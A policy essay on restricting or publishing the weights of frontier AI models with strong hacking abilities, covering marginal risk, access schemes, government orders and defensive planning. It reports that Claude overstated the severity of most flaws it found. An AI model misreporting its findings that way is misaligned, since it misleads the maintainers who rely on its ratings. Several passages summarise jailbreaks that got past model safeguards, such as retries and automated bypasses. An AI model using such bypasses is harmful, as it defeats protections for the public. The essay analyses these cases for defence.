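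Good evidence supports the premise about safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and risky biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. But another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can fix these weaknesses, whereas Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

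Open weights can weaken the safeguards of closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models to develop an automated way to bypass safeguards and found that it also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Defenders of openness reply by pointing to open-source software, where publication has mostly helped defence. Someone finds a flaw, the developers fix it, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI. Nobody fully understands how a large model works inside, so the cause of a fault may be hard to find. Someone who wants a dangerous ability also has no reason to install an update that removes it.

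That is a good answer about flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't settle whether open models help people defend other software. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against an intruder in July, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both are probably right about different defenders, because Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

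The Microsoft letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is true, but vetted access could give defenders such models without publishing them. The argument supports publication only where vetting is too slow, or where a closed model refuses legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face.

### What a model adds to existing means

A model that helps an attacker may make little difference if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore use a six-step test to assess **marginal risk**, the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. The middle column below gives their answers for automated searches for software flaws, and the last column applies the test to attacks on networks after the release of Kimi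 K3.1 Pro.

| Step | Finding software flaws, 2024 | Attacking networks, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attacker | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search | A criminal group has an agent carry out a whole attack |
| Risk without open models | Free search tools already exist | Closed models, bought normally or through illegal resellers |
| Defences without open models | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws | The same, plus months of fixes found with Mythos |
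| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by attackers | Results close to those of Mythos 5 on three ranges, but no attack publicly traced to Kimi |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems | Easy for some software companies, hard for hospitals and small firms |
| Assumptions and uncertainty | Defenders keep better tools, and stronger models don't tip the balance | Nobody knows which models most attackers use |

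In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, so the marginal-risk test doesn't always favour openness. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, and no good defence existed. The researchers also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, which helps explain why people who cited different studies kept failing to address each other's points.

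Their low estimate depended on the assumptions in the last row, which are now in doubt. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, have since written in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance" and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm can follow, because others can train the model further. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench in about two months of work on the same base model. The framework proposes agreed triggers for repeating the comparison. Defenders would then know if the risk had grown, but the released weights couldn't be recalled.

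The choice of baseline can also hide a rising risk. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the best one already available. Each release looks nearly harmless, but after twenty releases the chance is 6.7 times what it was (1.1^20). Testers can avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, such as March 2026, just before the Mythos announcement.

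Kapoor and colleagues say that marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing it, the harms of withholding it, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Counting the holders

The simplest argument for restriction is arithmetic. If each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

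`P = 1 - (1 - p)^n`

With p at 0.1%, the result depends enormously on n:

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Published weights can easily reach 10,000 people, but this calculation doesn't settle the case for keeping them private, because the 0.1% is invented and several of the formula's assumptions are partly false.

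It assumes that the holders' chances are independent, but they all depend on whether the model can enable a catastrophe at all, which is unknown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can, and that if it can, each holder has a 1% chance of causing one. Each holder's overall chance is still 0.1%. With ten holders, the chance of a catastrophe is still about 1%, but with 10,000 it is only about 10%, because more holders don't add any risk if the model can't enable a catastrophe.

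This calculation assumes that every holder has the same intent. Suppose instead that ten of the 10,000 holders want to cause a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, and the rest are harmless. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 40%. Turning away 9,000 harmless users wouldn't reduce it, but stopping five of the dangerous ones would reduce it to 23%. The number of holders is therefore a poor measure of danger if a developer can tell dangerous users from harmless ones, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up trying to screen users.

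The formula also assumes that one misuse is enough to cause a catastrophe. This may be true of an engineered pandemic. Most hacking does limited damage that society can repair, so the total harm matters more than the chance of at least one case. A model good at hacking can therefore be acceptable in the hands of more holders than a model that can design a pathogen.

Finally, the formula leaves out **improvement in defence**. If 10,000 holders each have a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and nothing changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 63%. If better defences halve each holder's chance every year, it is 18%.

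The same arithmetic applies when there are few holders. If three companies had exclusive control of a very powerful model, and each had a 2% chance of using it to seize power, the chance that at least one would do so is 5.9%, far higher than for the ten holders in the table. Each holder's chance probably falls when others have comparable models and can resist, so adding a holder can reduce one risk while it increases the other.

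### Openness and the race between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a broader analysis in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he meant promptly publishing source code and research ideas, and he was mainly concerned with AI far beyond human ability. He argues that if everyone has the same methods, more developers will be close to the front, and the leader can no longer pause without risking its lead. He imagines a safety measure that takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A developer who is six months ahead can build it, but one with a smaller lead must skip it or let a less careful rival overtake. The same pressure discourages safety measures that make a system slower.

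AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, so open-weight models might or might not catch up during a six-month pause. But Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to the open-weight developers, and neither publishes its best weights. Competition between closed companies therefore currently limits a pause more than openness does.

Bostrom also sees an advantage in openness, because it makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. When methods are public, the outcome depends more on computing power. He thinks a small group is less likely to control most of the world's computing power than to make a secret breakthrough. The size of today's largest chip orders makes this argument less reassuring than it was in 2017.

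Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to make AI systems more varied, because users can adapt them, and expect this variety to prevent one fault from causing failures everywhere. Bostrom disagrees on this point. He expects developers who share code to build similar systems with the same flaws. Both effects are plausible, because users may adapt Kimi for hundreds of purposes, but every version starts with whatever faults Moonshot left in the weights.

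### Restriction as a way to buy time

Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that it is impossible to permanently prevent the spread of dangerous models, as some advocates of restriction want to do. She notes that the frontier gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year. A government can therefore find out who is building the most powerful AI by watching a few huge data centres, but to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid, it would have to control a fixed level of capability that more people can reach each year.

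Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become both more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

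Toner doesn't conclude that everyone should publish everything. She calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an **adaptation buffer**, during which society can prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying the spread or by recognising sooner that the ability is coming. Anthropic did both in April 2026 when it withheld Mythos Preview and told the public what the model could do. If it had kept the model secret, the delay might have been just as long, but most defenders wouldn't have known to hurry.

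In the earlier example, with defences that halve the danger every year, waiting six months before release lowers the ten-year risk from 18% to about 13%. If nobody improves the defences during those months, the wait only postpones the harm.

The weakest part of this position is the length of the buffer. Toner wrote of open models following after "months or years", but for hacking the lag has been four to seven months, and a hospital may need longer than that to replace its old systems. She admits that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

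Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on defence. They argue that permanent restriction would require licences for releasing models and even for selling access to them, and that the restrictions could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train a model. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would help wherever an attack came from. They cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which have been free for years and came to be used mainly for defence. They also accept that restriction may help in the short run, so they differ little from Toner in practice.

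### Few holders, with outsiders watching

Another approach is to leave the most dangerous models with a few companies and limit what those companies can do. Bostrom thought it desirable to let outsiders contribute to a developer's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, even if the technology stayed private. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic procedures for the most important decisions, including who gets access, together with regulation that the companies can't capture.

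In principle this deals with both dangers, because criminals don't get the weights and the holders can't do whatever they like. But the power to inspect and block every model can make the government a danger too, and a coup may well start inside the government. An article in Lawfare warns that a review with unclear standards can reward good relations with officials more than safety.

Lawfare also notes that rules about release don't cover models that companies use only internally. This is a serious gap for limiting concentration, because only the company can use an unreleased model. Supervision would have to start before release, and the inspectors would need to be independent of both the company and the head of government. Such supervision is a better safeguard against concentration than trusting a company's good intentions, but it remains largely untested.

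Konwinski would rather add a different kind of holder, a research commons funded by governments, charities and companies, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He concedes that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies, but it could still give outsiders the knowledge to check what the companies say. But if it published the weights of its most capable models, the arguments about misuse would apply to it too.

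### Does reconstruction make restriction pointless?

A hobbyist published OpenMythos, a reconstruction of Mythos, within two weeks, but it offers only a design, without trained weights. An attacker who downloaded it in April couldn't use it to find flaws, so its release doesn't show that Anthropic gained nothing by withholding Mythos.

The reproduction tests support the objection better. Publicly available models found several of the flaws Anthropic had described, at least after a harness had narrowed the search. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore denied attackers fairly little help with finding flaws this way. It denied them more help with exploitation, where Mythos Preview had a clearer lead.

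That ability spread later. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at exploitation, about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges, followed after 211 days. Withholding the weights of Mythos Preview, rather than publishing them in April, delayed the spread by roughly five to seven months.

The gain is smaller if the alternative was an ordinary paid service with safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and did nearly as well on AISI's range. After 63 days Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone, although it diverted requests about hacking to a weaker model. The restriction also kept defenders outside the partner programme from using Mythos, though many of them benefited indirectly because the partners fixed software that everyone uses.

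Restriction slowed the spread of these skills by months but couldn't have stopped it. People disagree about how much that delay was worth. If Lambert is right that a leaked Mythos would only have sped up existing trends, the delay prevented some attacks but no disaster. Even then, software makers needed the time to issue fixes. Restriction would have been pointless if open-weight models had caught up within weeks or if nobody had used the delay, but neither happened in 2026.

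### Do open weights end concentration?

Open weights weaken the hold of the leading companies. A customer who loses access to the best closed model can switch to an open one that is a few months behind, which limits what a supplier can charge or demand. Many companies sell access to Moonshot's Kimi model, so its users don't depend on Moonshot either.

The leading companies still have abilities that nobody else has. Anthropic and OpenAI each used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and for some time almost nobody else knew about those weaknesses. No downloadable model is known to have found the same ones. If open models stay a constant time behind, the gap in ability also grows when progress speeds up. Open weights would therefore be least useful against a seizure of power during very rapid progress, when the danger would be greatest.

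Computing power also stays unequal, so the companies with the most chips get the most out of the same free model. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among the businesses that build on them, but not among chip makers or data centre owners. Publishing a model can also strengthen the company that releases it. Seger and colleagues point out that outside developers improve an open model for free, and that the company can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

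The supply of open weights also depends on a few companies. Meta was the best-known publisher of open models for years, but on 8 April 2026, the day after the Mythos announcement, it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The strongest open models now come from a few Chinese developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open weights would leave the lead in open models to other countries. Such rules would also do little to prevent misuse, since anyone could still download the Chinese weights. American customers would have fewer alternatives to the American companies that sell closed models.

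## How to decide who may use a capable model

The developer of a model like Claude Mythos can give it to approved users, sell it to everyone with safeguards, sell only the results of its work, or publish the weights after taking precautions. Companies tried all four between April and November 2026, and in June the American government forced two models offline. These four options differ in whether anyone can reverse them, how long they delay attackers, how many defenders they reach, and how much power they give to whoever decides.

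### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose its first partners for Mythos Preview because their software is widely used. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access for defensive work. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners would share what they learned "to the extent they're able", which allowed them to withhold much of it.

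When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so about 50 organisations using the model can protect billions of people who don't. This works for flaws in widely used software, but it does much less for a hospital with a badly configured network or old machines that no longer get updates.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO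 and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also joined.

Most hospitals, small software companies and independent researchers had to wait for access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 partners given access would be 0.2% of that number.

Choosing the partners also gave Anthropic power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their early access could disadvantage competitors that Anthropic left out. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work, but Anthropic was still running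 its own scheme in October.

### OpenAI's wider scheme

OpenAI put more weight on checking who its users are. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, combines identity checks with monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported on 14 April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme, and was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI also gave that version to the American and British testing institutes, CAISI and AISI.

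Approved users of the later GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals when they do authorised security work, though OpenAI still restricts requests that could enable real harm. An independent researcher has a better chance of getting access under this scheme than under the original Glasswing, where access usually depended on how important an organisation's software was. But a proven identity is weak evidence of good intentions, and an honest user's account can be stolen.

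Suppose 5,000 people apply for access and ten of them are dangerous. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 10% of the others lets in two dangerous people and about 4,490 honest defenders. Limiting access to 200 famous organisations might keep out all ten, but also more than 95% of the honest defenders. The check is better if monitoring can stop the two dangerous people before they do much damage, and worse if a single misuse would be catastrophic. The first condition is more realistic for hacking.

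The two companies' schemes later became more similar. On 6 October Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access. Any security team can apply, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into the level called Specialized Access.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for the approved

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the capabilities that approved partners get. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very innocent to get through. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the safeguards would also divert some legitimate security work.

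Unapproved defenders therefore get a strong model for writing software but a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.8, for finding flaws in it. They can still fix flaws that somebody else has found. This restriction mostly burdens honest people, since an attacker who is refused can switch to an open-weight model.

Safeguards like these also fail when someone finds a way round them, called a "jailbreak". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic admits that it probably can't make any model completely resistant, so it also monitors use and keeps customers' data for 30 days, which is a real drawback for a company with confidential code.

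Anthropic still splits access to its latest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the Mythos Preview price. For a small defender, getting approval is now a bigger obstacle than price.

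Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a middle route the company added in August, which gives customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. A business customer selects a code repository in Anthropic's Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and a person has to approve every fix. Anthropic is also helping security companies build the model into their own products in the same way.

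This is probably the best compromise so far for defenders who don't need to experiment with attacks. It still carries some risk because a list of flaws can also help an attacker. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that customers own, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository, so the company still has to know who its customers are.

### What the head start achieved

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser after searching its code with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The Mythos search led to about twelve times as many, though Mozilla may also have searched longer or used better tools.

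Mozilla has paid engineers, owns its code and can send updates to its users quickly. Few open-source projects have all three advantages. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has also released new versions faster since September. They warn against judging security by counts of CVEs, the official identifiers for known flaws, because companies needn't assign them to flaws they find themselves. The 271 fixes also didn't remove every flaw. In November OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)).

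Results for open-source software in general are much less impressive. Anthropic (2026) lists on its disclosure dashboard the total numbers of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found by 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
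| Fixed in a released update | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In the ledger behind the dashboard, Garrity found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By his count, maintainers had fixed 4.3% of the reported flaws, compared with 12.4% by the dashboard's count.

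KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the 629 includes every fix a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never answered Anthropic's report. The 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs.

The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number marked fixed rose by only 15 between early September and early November, from 202 to 217. But the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 over roughly the same two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) gives for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the subject, although its individual figures match Anthropic's.

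Even by the larger count, 4,458 reported flaws have no known fix. At 208 fixes every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them all. Many of the reports may not deserve a fix, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had judged 25 reports from a recent batch by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Someone still has to read each report, though other projects may receive better ones because curl is unusually well tested.

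Claude also tends to overstate the severity of its findings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would have little idea which findings to address first.

VulnCheck also argues that the flaws matter little to attackers, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. But the low count could equally mean that maintainers fixed most of the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

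These totals exclude what the partners fixed in their own products. In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Companies had also used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

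The head start therefore helped volunteers far less than it helped organisations with spare engineers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two days after the November count, when most of the open-source reports were still unresolved. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. At the launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to find flaws and write fixes, but they can't pay a person to check the results. A similar programme would probably achieve more if it spent a larger share of its money on maintainers' time.

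### Publishing weights with precautions

Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and credited its GLM models with finding over 2,400 flaws.

Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update. A maintainer who received a report on the first day of the delay might just have finished a fix when the weights came out, but most users wouldn't have installed it yet. The delay also added little to the 129 days that had already passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay was probably useful mainly as a warning, and Z.ai could have given more warning by announcing the model's abilities earlier.

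Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the open release, to make the model itself less dangerous. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

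The cuts removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher on the same test.

AISI's independent tests don't support a stronger reading of Moonshot's statement, since K3.1 Pro did about as well in them as Mythos 5. AISI couldn't tell whether the cuts had the effect Moonshot reports, because it had no uncut version to compare. But the released model could still carry out whole attacks, whatever the company removed.

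Anthropic's explanation of Mythos suggests why removing examples of attacks from the training data achieves little. It attributes the model's cyber abilities to general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Cutting enough data to remove that skill would also spoil the product. Someone with enough computing power can also train the missing material back in. Filtering data is still worth doing, since it is harder to undo than a trained refusal, but a defender shouldn't treat it as a substitute for the delay from withholding weights.

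### What happened when Washington intervened

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown that night, and an American official confirmed the letter in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

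According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

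If that account is correct, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is fairly easy to check because it named the models and described the tasks. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power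 for joint research.

This episode is good evidence that a closed model can be withdrawn within hours. It also shows that defenders have little protection when a government suddenly uses that power. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic was still negotiating on 30 June. A hospital outside the United States might reasonably want an open-weight model in reserve, since no order can switch off the hospital's own copy.

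### Rules that governments could adopt

Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair procedure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

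Blocking training is the only one of these powers that works before any weights exist, so it could also cover models that a company uses only internally. But officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone could test it, and an American law wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. That objection is weaker if the law applies only to the few developers at the frontier, since Anthropic would be among the first it restricted.

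The European Union's AI Act excuses developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

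Kimi K3 shows how arbitrary that threshold can be. If Moonshot used as much data as for Kimi K2, K3's first training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. The extra post-training probably took K3.1 Pro over it. A small error in the estimate could mean that K3 is over it too, although its ability to attack a network would be the same. Regulators can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which would affect companies that host it but not copies people have already downloaded.

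The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on 20 November about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They warn that companies that adopt the Chinese models now might need years to remove them.

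Such a ban could reduce the government's dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of hidden faults in the weights. It would not stop criminals from using the same models. It could also take a useful tool from defenders in the places attackers most want to reach, unless American companies publish something equally good first. The first recommendation is therefore safe only if the second is carried out.

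Controls on chips work more slowly, and they do little to restrict single copies of a published model. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls didn't stop Moonshot from producing one of the strongest open-weight models, though they may have delayed it or raised its cost.

### Comparing the choices

The order of decisions also matters. A developer can start with approved partners, then add verified professionals and scanning services, and publish the weights last, but it can't take these steps in reverse. The delays in the table come from 2026 and could be much shorter or longer for another model.

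| Choice | Reversible? | Delay gained against attackers | Defenders reached | Power conferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved partners only (Mythos Preview) | Yes | About five to seven months | About 200 organisations, and the users of their software | Much, to the developer |
| Verified professionals (OpenAI's scheme, Anthropic's tiers) | Yes, account by account | Similar, if the checks work | Potentially thousands | Much, to the developer, though less if it publishes clear criteria |
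| Results only (Claude Security) | Yes | Similar, with some risk from the lists of flaws | Business customers, for their own code | Some, to the developer and its partners |
| General release with safeguards (Fable 5) | Yes | Until someone finds a universal jailbreak or an open model catches up | Everyone, but with little help for security work | Some, to the developer, which sets the filters |
| Weights after a short wait (GLM-5.3) | No | Two weeks | Everyone who can run or rent the model | Little, because the developer gives up control |
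| Weights with hacking data removed (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | No | Probably very little | Everyone who can run or rent the model | Little |
| Emergency order against one model (June 2026) | Yes, lifted after 18 days | Almost none, if weaker models can do the same | Fewer than before | Much, to the government |
| Legal power to block training or release | Yes, until weights are public | As long as the block lasts, within one country's reach | None directly | Much, to the government, unless courts and clear rules limit it |
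| Chip controls | Yes | Unknown | None directly | Much, to governments that control the supply |
| Ban on Chinese models in sensitive work | Yes, but slowly | None | Fewer, unless good substitutes exist | Some, to the government and American suppliers |

For a model whose main danger is hacking, the first three choices work best together, with the developer widening access as its checks improve. Waiting is worth little if maintainers can't use the time to make repairs, so before opening the next stage, a developer should consider how fast repairs are being made as well as how strong rival models are. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would justify staying at the first stage much longer.

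## How an organisation can plan its defences

Most organisations have no say in who may use a capable model, and can only decide how ready they will be when attackers get one. Peter Haigh writes in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. A planner can respond in seven steps, starting with a date.

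### Step 1: turn test results into a date

When testers find that a closed model can do something new, an organisation can treat the result as a warning that people will probably be able to download a comparable model after the usual lag, which AISI put at four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure at the longer end. It makes sense to plan for four months, because spending some money three months earlier than necessary is better than risking a break-in.

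The lag before an open-weight equivalent appears starts on the day the developer releases the closed model, and test results can come out much later. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had just solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. Both belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra family, whose first version came out in September. If that version was one of the two, an open-weight equivalent could arrive between January and April 2027. An organisation that counted from the NCSC's post would expect it between April and July, and so plan at least two months too late.

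Four months is not a guaranteed minimum. Kimi K3 finished one complete attack on an AISI range only about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. For slow work, the exact lag matters less than the time the work takes:

`latest start = release of the closed model + shortest lag - time the work takes`

With a four-month lag, a job that takes three months can begin a month after the release and still finish in time. A job that takes a year would have to begin eight months before the release, when there is no warning to act on. An organisation can therefore use test results to time quick work, but it has to do slow work on a standing schedule.

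### Step 2: assume an attacker whom no provider can stop

A threat model describes who might attack and what they could do. Older ones often include the assumption that attackers need rare skills, or that a provider will notice them and close their accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware faces no bans, monitoring or usage limits.

Refusals are a weak obstacle too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience with DeepSeek supports their finding about open-weight models.

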